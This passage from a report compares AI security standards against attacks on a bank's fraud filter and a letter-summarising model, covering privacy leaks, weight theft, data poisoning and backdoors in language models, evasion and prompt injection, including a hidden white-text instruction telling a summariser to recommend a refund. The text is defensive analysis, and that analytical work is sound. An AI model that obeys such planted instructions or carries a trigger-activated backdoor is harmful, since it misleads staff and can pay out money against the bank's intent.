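### Comparing controls one by one

The OWASP AI Exchange makes this comparison in more detail. For many of the controls in its more than 300 pages, it lists the relevant ISO standards and briefly notes the gap that remains. These notes appear in chapters such as *Input threats* and *General controls*. Three of them show how the assessments differ.

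| Control for AI | General or management standard | Gap according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the organisation's use of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | None: the standard covers the control fully |
| Managing information security | ISO/IEC 27000 to 27005 | Processes fully covered, but managers must consider three additional attack surfaces |
| Monitoring use of a model | ISO/IEC 27002, controls 8.15 (logging) and 8.16 (monitoring activities) | Fully covered, but with no details on the patterns of AI attacks |

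OWASP states no reservation in the first note. In the second, from a May 2024 version of the guide, OWASP argues in almost the same words as ENISA that the ISO standards apply to AI systems because AI systems are IT systems. The three attack surfaces are the development of the model, its use, and the application built around it.

The note on monitoring shows that "fully" can still leave large gaps. Suppose a fraudster sends the bank 5,000 payments, each one euro larger than the last, to find the amount at which it starts blocking them. Every request is valid and comes from a registered shop. A bank that follows ISO/IEC 27002 will have logged the requests, but its staff may be looking for failed logins and see nothing wrong. OWASP advises recording the inputs, outputs and model version, and searching for suspicious series of inputs as well as suspicious single inputs.

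AI logs also need more detail to be useful as evidence. Some models can give different answers to the same input, so a digitally signed record of the answer proves little by itself. OWASP recommends a signature that ties the answer to the input, the model version and the settings, so that an investigator can understand what happened. It similarly criticizes ISO/IEC 42001, which includes monitoring but describes it in general terms.

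OWASP's rating of "fully" and a coverage grade of 0 can both be right for the same text, because OWASP judges whether a standard contains the right kind of control, even if the text never mentions the threat. A security manager deciding what to buy will find OWASP's rating more useful, since the bank can extend its existing logging system. But an assessor can't tell whether the bank watches for probing just from knowing that it follows ISO/IEC 27002.

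According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the project contributed 70 pages each to prEN 18282 and ISO/IEC 27090, and its founder, Rob van der Veer, is a co-editor in the European work on standards for the AI Act. People who write AI-specific standards have some reason to find the general ones lacking, so OWASP is more convincing when it writes that a general standard "covers this control fully".

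### How NIST adapts its general catalogues

In the United States, NIST is writing the kind of guidance that Bezombes and colleagues called for. It already has a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST plans four for AI, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and the developers of AI. The bank's fraud filter would come under predictive AI.

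NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, explains how NIST selects and adapts controls. NIST first matches the attacks in its taxonomy with controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming it applies NIST's "moderate" baseline, a standard selection for systems whose failure would do serious harm. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use in question, which can mean rewording the requirement, filling in a value that the catalogue leaves open, or adding to the explanatory discussion.

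The outline works through 11 controls as examples. NIST adds to the discussion in all 11 and doesn't reword any of the requirements. It fills in a value in one control, which calls for vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. These examples are good evidence that general controls apply to AI once somebody explains how. However, the sample is small, NIST chose it to illustrate the format, and NIST also asks reviewers whether AI needs controls that the catalogue lacks.

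Six of the 11 controls are outside the moderate baseline. One of the six is meant to prevent exfiltration, the removal of data from a system without permission. A bank with decent ordinary security might therefore lack all six, even though all 11 are in the catalogue. NIST proposes 48 more controls for the overlay, including differential privacy, which adds noise to data or results so that they reveal little about any one person, and automatic voltage control for the power supply. The catalogue evidently covers more of both machine learning and hardware than the phrase "AI is software" suggests.

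NIST's tailored text applies least privilege, the rule that everybody gets only the access they need, to programs as well as people. The training pipeline, the service that runs the model and any monitoring agent would each have a separate identity, with access only to specific data, models and computers. At the bank, the program that retrains the fraud model could then read labelled payments but not edit them.

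The text on denial of service is less finished. It describes the danger of a system overloading itself through repeated, uncontrolled model updates, which a general security manager might well miss. But the outline links this control to only one attack in NIST's taxonomy, model extraction, which threatens confidentiality rather than availability. This is probably a slip in an early draft, but it shows that matching attacks with controls takes more care than the tidy format suggests.

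NIST says organisations don't have to use the overlays, and almost all the AI-specific material in the 11 examples is in the discussion. That material would get grade 2. The project is also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, then by the end of June 2026. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had the January outline as its latest text when it was updated on 20 October 2026. The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

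In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy with the same title as the 2025 edition but a focus on attacks against AI agents. Comments are due by 18 December. The overlays use the attack numbers from the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to revise the overlays' links to the taxonomy.

NIST's other project, the Cyber AI Profile, helps managers decide what to do first. Megas and colleagues start with the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks. They propose a priority for each outcome, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), in each of three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Where they find nothing specific to AI, they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

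That phrase marks where general practice is enough, so the profile is a useful test of the ENISA argument. For securing AI systems, the phrase is the only advice given on four of the first eight outcomes. The other four have additions for AI. One addition, with priority 1, is to identify which business results depend on AI and make sure users know how to recognise its mistakes. All eight outcomes concern governance, where AI should make the least difference, so general practice is probably enough for a smaller share of the outcomes on technical protection. Megas and colleagues also call setting priorities "a subjective exercise".

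The profile is no closer to completion than the overlays. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025, received more than 1,400 comments according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), and held three working sessions in April and May 2026. In mid-November, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

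## Confidentiality: protecting training data, models and prompts

Access controls of the kind ISO/IEC 27002 describes keep unauthorized users out of a bank's files, but they do much less to stop authorized customers from learning about a model through its answers. For example, an online shop that pays the bank for fraud scores is allowed to submit payments and read the scores. Each score depends on the model's weights, and the weights depend on the training data, so with enough queries the shop can work backwards from the scores to either.

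### How secrets leave through a model's answers

Membership inference tests whether one person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on training examples than on similar new ones, and the attacker looks for that extra confidence. With the bank's fraud filter, a positive result reveals little, because nearly every customer's payments are in the training data. But if a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who shows that a man's record was in the training data learns his diagnosis.

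In model inversion, the attacker tries to infer what the training records contain. For example, an attacker who knows everything about a customer except her income may be able to tell which figure fits best by trying plausible incomes and comparing the model's answers. Language models can also reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which researchers usually call training data extraction.

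Model extraction targets the model itself. A rival can train a copy on the scores from a bank's fraud-detection model. The copy gives nearly the same answers, though its weights may be quite different, and the rival has the product without having paid for the data. A fraudster with such a copy can study it in private to find payments that would get past the original.

Generative AI is vulnerable to prompt leakage, in which a user gets the model to repeat its system prompt. This can happen because no reliable barrier separates the system prompt from the user's text. The damage depends on what the developer put in the prompt. Leaked instructions about tone would be embarrassing at most, but a leaked password would give the user access to other systems.

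OWASP recommends limiting the number of requests and hiding the model's confidence, because many attacks rely on detailed output. The bank could return "block" or "allow" instead of a score of 0.93, but shops may need the score to decide which orders to check by hand. OWASP also says that limiting requests may be impractical for some uses, including real-time fraud detection. A limit works better against copying a model, which takes a great many answers, than against a membership test on one person, which may need only one.

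### How well membership inference works

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested these attacks on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights on Asclepius, a collection of synthetic clinical notes, then measured how well attacks distinguished notes in the training set from notes outside it. Their own method, HT-MIA, focuses on tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts poorly, and uses a second model for comparison.

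The HT-MIA attack had an AUC of 77.4%, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen training note above a randomly chosen outside note about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker can set a stricter threshold to reduce false positives. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside notes, HT-MIA recognised 6.64% of the training notes, and a competing method, the Ratio attack, recognised 12.2%.

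The harm from the Ratio attack's 12.2% detection rate depends on whom the attacker tests. If the attacker tests 1,000 people in the training set and 1,000 outside it, the attack would correctly flag 122 and wrongly flag 10, so 92% of the people flagged would be in the set. If the number outside the set were 99,000, the attack would wrongly flag 990, and only 11% of the people flagged would be in the set. The attack is therefore most dangerous to people whom somebody already suspects of being in the data.

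The result also depends heavily on which attack the tester chooses. A developer who used only HT-MIA would report a leak of 6.64% at that threshold, although the Ratio attack reveals almost twice as much leakage from the same model. In the paper's other tests, HT-MIA often performs worse than two newer methods when few false positives are allowed.

These figures come from fine-tuning on a specialised collection, and they don't carry over to a model's original training on huge amounts of web text. Evidence about original training is harder to get because the strongest attacks require the attacker to train many reference models, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Earlier researchers had therefore used weaker attacks, or strong ones on small models. Hayes and colleagues ran experiments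 on models with up to one billion weights, a seventieth of the size of the Llama model. A developer whose large model resists a weak attack has learned little about how it would fare against a strong one.

### What the standards demand

Provision 5.2.1-4 of EN 304 223 requires developers, operators, data custodians and end-users to protect sensitive data, such as training or test data, against unauthorised access. ETSI refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause deals with the supply chain and has no provisions on the subject. Provision 5.2.2-3 is more specific and allows training data only in training and development environments, unless the data are based on public sources. A bank, for example, can't leave a copy of its labelled payment data on a live server.

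These two requirements don't stop a shop from drawing conclusions from fraud scores, because the shop never accesses the data. The advice in Provision 5.2.5-4 to check outputs for reverse engineering does apply to this method, and it covers both the training data and non-public aspects of the model. Provision 5.1.3-1 lists model inversion and membership inference among the attacks that threat modelling "should" address.

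A developer who follows all this advice still doesn't know how large a leak is acceptable. Recognising 12% of the patients in a training set might count as a failure at one company and a tolerable risk at another. ETSI lets operators take cost into account when choosing controls, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". That is reasonable for a company's own secrets, but with patient records, the company decides how much risk to tolerate while the patients suffer most of the harm from a leak.

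prEN 18282 has the broadest definition. In clause 3.2.7, a confidentiality attack can extract, infer or reconstruct sensitive information about training data, model parameters or proprietary behaviour, and CEN-CENELEC explicitly includes system prompts. A note lists model inversion, membership inference and model extraction. Membership inference has no definition of its own, and the cross-reference after the term leads to "inference" in the sense of reasoning from premises, which is no help to a reader who wants to know what the attack is.

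The free sample of the draft includes this definition but only the headings of the most important clauses. Clause 10.4 contains the measures, clause 11.6 is headed "Confidentiality testing" and clause 11.9 is headed "Acceptance criteria". According to the scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. The draft scores 1 because only the definition and headings are available, but it would score 4 if the full text sets a limit on leaks and a way to measure them.

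ISO27001security's list of the threats in ISO/IEC 27090 groups membership inference with model inversion, and describes "model stealing" as the theft of a model, its training data and its prompts. This category is wide enough to include attacks that need different defences. Limits on requests can slow a rival who copies a model through its answers, but they have no effect on an employee who takes the model file.

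ISO/IEC 27091 focuses on personal data. The draft that ISO27001security reviewed gives generic advice against these attacks, such as limiting access, filtering inputs and outputs, and anonymising or pseudonymising the data. Removing names does not always prevent re-identification. NIST (2023), in a draft guide to differential privacy, describes how Latanya Sweeney re-identified the medical record of the governor of Massachusetts in 1997 from gender, zip code and birth date. She found that these three details single out 87% of the US population. A hospital that replaces names with numbers but keeps those details may train a model that leaks them.

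### Differential privacy puts a number on the leak

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

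and the same holds with D₁ and D₂ exchanged. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise. A smaller ε means more noise, stronger privacy and less accurate results. The original definition has no δ, which allows the guarantee to fail in rare cases.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D₁ include Anna's record and D₂ leave it out, and let S be all the trained models that would lead an attacker to conclude that Anna was in the data. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

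TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the opposite conclusion, that Anna was not in the data, gives another limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ)

The lower of the two applies. If δ is small enough to ignore, the caps are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 55% |
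| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing because it is above 100%. Under the second formula's limit, an attacker could still recognise almost everyone. The Ratio attack recognised 12.2% of the clinical notes at a false-positive rate of 1%. A guarantee with ε = 2 would have ruled out that result, but one with ε = 4 would not.

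These are upper bounds on what the best possible attack could achieve, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. A model with ε = 8 may resist every known attack, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't establish that it will.

If a standard contained the sentence "The bank shall use differential privacy", it would get grade 3, but the bank could conform with ε = 8, which gives no useful guarantee.

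A value for ε would not be enough either. NIST's draft describes several other choices that can empty the guarantee of meaning:

- δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise, a procedure that publishes one random person's record in full can satisfy the definition. With a million customers, δ = 0.00001 would already be too large.
- The guarantee has to cover the right unit. If it covers single payments, an attacker may be unable to tell whether one payment was in the data but still discover that a customer pays a clinic every week. NIST recommends protecting everything that a person contributes, and considers this choice in many ways more important than ε.
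- Privacy losses add up. If the bank retrains its filter every month on the same customers with ε = 1, simple addition gives a total of 12 after a year.

### How large ε may be

NIST published the final version of its guidance on differential privacy, SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. The 2023 draft reported a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but it also noted that many organisations use values up to 20 and described the choice of ε as an open question. NIST called the document a first step towards standards and wrote that a standard for these guarantees should prescribe parameter settings. When the final version came out, NIST still listed a lack of standards as an obstacle to using differential privacy.

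A NIST blog post is more permissive, describing values of ε below 5 as conservative and reporting that values from 5 to 20 also give robust protection in a variety of cases. One reason it gives is that nobody had successfully attacked deployed systems that used large values. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard skilled people had tried. A developer could therefore cite NIST in support of an ε of 1, 5 or nearly 20.

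Damien Desfontaines, who writes about differential privacy, shows how much an attacker can learn in the worst case when ε is large. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that Anna was in the data, or odds of 1 to 9. Under differential privacy, seeing the result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 7, they can rise to about 122 to 1, or more than 99% certainty. With ε = 1, the attacker's estimate can rise to only 23%.

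The same calculation can run in reverse. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose that the data holder first decide how good an attacker's odds may become, then convert that limit to ε. In the simple case above, a hospital that wants to keep an attacker's 10% suspicion from rising above 50% needs e^ε to be at most 9, so ε can be at most about 2.2. A hospital board can discuss such a limit much more easily than ε.

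Specialists disagree widely about acceptable values of ε. The experts in *We Need a Standard* (2025) suggested values from 0.001 to 20, ideally no more than 4. One considered anything above 10 "basically no privacy", while another thought even 20 might be acceptable for data with many attributes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, calls values up to 1 strong and values up to 10 reasonable, but describes the guarantee above 10 as vacuous on its own. The "reasonable" range includes ε = 8, though the guide strongly encourages developers who use values in that range to test for leaks as well.

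Strict values of ε can make a model useless. The same guide reports that developers can't currently achieve such low values in practice when they train large models on text or images. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) sets ε at about 13.4 for a model that predicts heart disease, because values below 1 typically reduced predictions to guesswork. A committee that required ε = 1 for everything would probably rule out many medical models, but allowing 13.4 would let developers advertise an almost meaningless privacy guarantee.

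*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns against that kind of labelling and questions whether any ε other than 0 has a clear interpretation. That goes too far, since a cap of 0.27% on the best possible attack is clear enough. But the paper is right that the same ε can leave one dataset more vulnerable than another, because the cap doesn't show how close a real attack will come to it. A committee could set the permitted leak and let developers derive ε from it, much as Pathiraja and Reiter suggest, rather than choose one ε for every system.

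ISO/IEC 20889:2018, a standard on removing identifying details from data, covers differential privacy. According to OpenDP, which develops tools for the technique, the standard's introduction to it reads like informative text, even though parts of the standard are normative. The standard also covers only the version without δ.

### Stolen weights

Differential privacy protects the people whose data trained a model, but not the model itself. A rival can copy a differentially private model through its answers as easily as any other, and a thief with a stolen password or a bribed employee's help can download its weights. The bank can't recall the stolen copy, and the thief can run it on a private computer, where limits on requests and monitoring no longer apply. OWASP warns that many attacks through a model's inputs become much easier once the attacker can see its internals.

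The right protection for a model's weights depends partly on their size. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer in about 19 minutes. If the server can send out only one gigabyte a day, the theft takes 140 days and somebody has a good chance of noticing. A 50-megabyte fraud filter is small enough to be stolen at once without exceeding that limit.

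Provision 5.2.1-4.2 of EN 304 223 requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or weights could be confidential. ETSI doesn't specify what the protections should be proportionate to, so one assessor might accept a password and an encrypted disk, while another expects an isolated network and two people to approve every download. The provision also applies only to developers, so a company that runs somebody else's weights is instead subject to provision 5.2.1-2, a more general duty to secure its assets.

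prEN 18282 leaves most of this problem to other standards, because copying a file from a badly protected server is a matter of conventional security. A note to the definition describes confidentiality attacks as exploiting outputs, responses or interfaces.

In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, took a more precise approach by proposing five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should withstand, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. Levels like these would make clear what "proportionate" means. The bank could aim to withstand ordinary criminals, a leading AI developer could aim to withstand a foreign intelligence service, and an assessor would know what to check in each case. But RAND's levels were only a research proposal. EN 304 223, the standard adopted the following year, has no levels and doesn't list RAND's report among its references.

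### Coverage grades

The grades for prEN 18282 are based on its headings and definitions, so the full clauses may justify higher ones. The grades for the two ISO/IEC documents are based on ISO27001security's descriptions of them.

| Attack | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 (draft) | ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC 27091 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model inversion | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
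| Model extraction | 3 | 1 | 2 | Not a privacy topic |
| Prompt leakage | 0 | 1 | 2 | Not a privacy topic |
| Theft of weights | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not a privacy topic |

EN 304 223 scores 3 for model extraction because of provision 5.2.2-2, on APIs, which sets no pass mark. A useful test would have to measure separately how often a copy agrees with the original on the payments the original blocks. The bank blocks only 1,600 payments in a million, so a worthless copy that approves everything would still agree with the original on 99.84% of all payments.

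The zero for prompt leakage is debatable. ETSI treats prompts mainly as something to document. Developers must keep an audit trail that includes prompts, should log changes to system prompts, and may share that log with end-users. A generous grader could give a 2 by applying the advice on "non-public aspects of the model", but ETSI defines a system prompt as an input to the model, so it is hard to count as an aspect of it. Weak coverage here does limited harm, because developers can write system prompts on the assumption that users will read them. A hospital can't avoid the risk of membership inference in a similar way, because it can't train a model on patients without using their records.

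## Integrity: poisoned data, altered models and misleading inputs

A hash, or digital fingerprint, shows only whether a file has changed since somebody computed the hash. Many attacks on the integrity of a machine-learning model happen before then or leave the stored files unchanged.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Stage | What a hash check reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples or their labels | Collection, training, updating | Later changes to stored records, but not records that were false on arrival |
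| Model poisoning | Ready-made weights or other components | Before or during training | A swap after the supplier published the hash, but not a fault already in the file |
| Evasion | An input to the finished model | Inference | Nothing, because data and weights are unchanged |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's own text | Inference | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document or web page that the model reads | Inference | Later changes to a stored document, but not instructions its author put there |

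### Poisoned training data

Some attackers poison data to make a model worse in general. If enough of the labels used to train a bank's fraud filter are false, the filter misses more frauds, and the bank may notice when it tests the new version. Other attackers plant a back door, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a certain trigger. The trigger could be a phrase for a language model, or an odd combination of amount and shop for the fraud filter. The bank's testing data almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the filter's precision and recall look normal.

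Models that learn continuously are more exposed to poisoned data. OWASP's *Development-time threats* notes that such a model brings part of its training data into the live system, where the data also need protection. Bezombes and colleagues consider it very challenging to check the quality of data in real time. A false payment could affect the model's weights within hours, before the cardholder has had time to report it.

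Standards bodies disagree about what counts as data poisoning. ETSI limits it to malicious data in training datasets. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, also includes data used during inference or retrieval (when a system looks up documents before it answers), a definition adapted from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. Under prEN 18282, a false article planted in the bank's help pages would be data poisoning even if nobody trained a model on it.

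### How many poisoned documents it takes

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. On this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each of these eight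 set-ups and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

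The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

So few poisoned documents are hard to find by inspection. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents, and the developer's staff read 100,000 of them at random. They would have about a 9% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents. Requiring 99.99% of the text to be clean wouldn't help either, because it would allow about 60 times as much poisoned text as the attack needed.

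Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern with other back doors. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They got a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

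It is unclear from the study whether 250 documents could subvert a finished chatbot. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and complex ones, such as an AI agent acting maliciously in a particular situation, may take more documents. Developers also train a model further to make it helpful and safe, and the researchers didn't test whether a back door planted earlier would survive that. They put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the largest models.

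### Altered models and back doors

In the AI Act, model poisoning means tampering with ready-made components used in training. Suppose the bank downloads a language model to summarise letters from customers who dispute a payment. If an intruder replaces the weights on the download server, the bank can find out by checking the file against a hash that the supplier published elsewhere. But this check won't detect a back door that one of the supplier's employees planted before release, because the supplier computed the hash from the poisoned file.

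The bank can also test the model before using it. But as Souly and colleagues point out, ordinary evaluations can miss a back door because the model misbehaves only under very specific conditions. In their fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models still mostly refused harmful requests when the prompt contained a phrase that resembled the trigger. A tester would have to find the exact trigger, without responses to similar phrases to guide the search.

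Inspecting the training data may not reveal a back door, even if the supplier shares the data. Souly and colleagues describe work by Wassim Bouaziz and others, who made a model learn secret responses that never appear in its training text. The bank also cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a back door. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text, the back door slowly weakened, but at a different rate for each of the three mixtures of poisoned data they tried.

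Bezombes and colleagues write that model poisoning is easy during continuous learning, when the attacker feeds in bad data. The Act would call this data poisoning. Both kinds of attack may do the same damage to the model, but the bank has to look for data poisoning in its own incoming payments and for model poisoning, in the Act's sense, at its supplier.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, a fraudster changes the payment rather than the training data or the model's weights. A purchase of €480 might get a fraud score of 0.93 and be blocked, while one of €455 from the same device two hours later scores 0.40 and goes through. Bezombes and colleagues compare evasion to an optical illusion.

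The difficulty of crafting a misleading input depends on what the attacker knows. OWASP estimates that an attacker with no knowledge of the model typically needs thousands of queries, and one who knows it fully needs about a tenth as many. Tens of queries may be enough for an adversarial patch, a visible change to one small area, such as a sticker on a road sign. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a similar model and needs no queries to the target. A rate limit of one request a minute would stretch 10,000 queries over about a week, which hinders an attacker who experiments on the bank's own system but has no effect on a transfer attack.

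The bank could look for unusual payments instead. OWASP considers this often ineffective against evasion because attackers design their inputs to look normal, although patches may still stand out. Hiding the score slows the attacker's search, but attackers can still change a payment slightly and see whether the decision changes. OWASP warns that this kind of defence is fragile if used alone.

prEN 18282 has two definitions that don't quite match. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would leave out a large sticker. Its definition of model evasion has no such limit and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The clause on measures names both adversarial attacks and model evasion in its heading, so it should cover the sticker too.

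### Prompt injection

An evasion attack misleads a model with data, while prompt injection uses instructions. A language model may treat other text as instructions because nothing reliably separates that text from what the developer wrote. The user types the instruction in direct prompt injection, while in indirect prompt injection someone hides it in material the model will read later.

For example, a customer could send the bank a letter with a line in white type on a white background, telling the model to recommend a refund. The employee who asks for a summary may never see the line. Checking the letter's hash would not reveal the attack, because the letter is exactly what the customer sent.

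Access controls do little here because the employee is allowed to open the letter, and rate limits do little because, as OWASP notes, a single attempt may be enough. The bank can do more to limit the consequences by restricting what the model can do. If the model can only write summaries, the worst result is a bad recommendation, which the employee may reject, but if it can also issue refunds, the letter can cause it to pay out money directly.

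### Measuring resistance to evasion

One way to measure a model's resistance is to attack it. The fast gradient sign method makes a single change to an input x whose true label is y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; w), y))

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong score, and the gradient ∇ₓ shows whether to raise or lower each number in the input to increase that penalty. The tester chooses ε, the size of the change. Projected gradient descent is a stronger method that takes many smaller steps and brings the input back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

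Suppose the filter misses 200 of a tester's 1,000 fraudulent payments before any changes and 500 afterwards. Its misclassification rate on frauds rises from 20% to 50%. A better attack might get 700 through, so the test shows only that the filter is at least this vulnerable.

The other way is to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the decision. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved such a guarantee for randomised smoothing. The bank makes many copies of a payment, adds random noise to each, runs the filter on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the total change to the payment is smaller than the certified radius:

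R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so

R ≈ 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

If the filter measures amounts in units of €100, a fraudster who changes only the amount has to change it by at least €32 to get a different answer. Changes to several details combine as in Pythagoras' theorem, so changing both the amount and the time by 0.25 gives a total of about 0.35, which is outside the radius of 0.32.

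More noise doesn't necessarily give a larger radius, because the filter's answers may become less consistent. If σ doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 but p_A falls to 0.7 and p_B rises to 0.3, R drops to about 0.26. The bank also has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies. Even if 1,000 copies all give the same answer at a σ of 0.25, the bank can certify a radius of only about 0.62 with 99.9% confidence. That requires running the filter 1,000 times for one payment.

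The guarantee leaves out a good deal:

- **Larger changes.** If the filter records a new device as 1 and a known device as 0, a fraudster who gets hold of a known device changes the input by 1, far outside the radius.
- **Changes that people can't see.** A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Making each of them one step brighter on the usual scale of 0 to 255 is invisible, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the total change is about 1.5, nearly five times the radius.
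- **Wrong answers.** A fraud that the filter already considers honest can have a large certified radius, which shows only that the mistake is stable.
- **Poisoned training.** The proof takes the trained model as given, including any back door.
- **Text.** The distance between two sentences has no obvious numerical measure, and one added instruction can reverse the meaning of a prompt.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series standardises

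The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, so it doesn't apply to the bank's filter if that filter consists of decision trees, as many fraud filters do. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods.

Part 2 is a full international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It covers formal methods, which are used to try to prove that a network, treated as a mathematical function, has a stated property. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. One example in the standard is that an image correctly classified as a car should still be classified as a car when rotated by up to 5 degrees.

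A proof of that property is local, meaning it holds for only one image. A global proof covers every possible input, but someone has to specify which inputs are valid. Engineers can do this for a system that prevents aircraft collisions, where each input has a clear meaning. It is much harder for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. ISO/IEC also acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale.

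Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is a draft from December 2025. It covers statistical methods, which test a network on samples. These methods can't prove that no failure exists, but they can explore a wider range of inputs and find counterexamples. The catalogue entry for the 16-page draft lists the vote as closed but the standard as still under development.

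The clause of Part 3 on measuring adversarial robustness is only two sentences long. It proposes measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, and names attack methods, including the two described above. The draft doesn't specify how large that maximum should be. It doesn't mention randomised smoothing, but describes another way to estimate the smallest change that would alter a decision. ISO/IEC recommends using that estimate only to compare models, not as an absolute measure.

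Under Part 3, a company has to set its own threshold before a test and justify it. In one method, the system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. This can favour the worse model. Suppose one fraud filter's recall falls from 80% to 60% under attack and another's from 30% to 25%. With a threshold of ten percentage points, the second filter passes and the first fails, although the first still catches more than twice as many frauds.

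The draft is stronger on repeated testing. Companies have to collect representative data regularly while the system is in use and check it against the same thresholds. If a network learns continuously, they have to test each update on both the new data and the old. These tests could reveal a poisoned update that makes the fraud filter worse overall, but they wouldn't reveal a back door unless the data contained the trigger.

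### What the security standards demand

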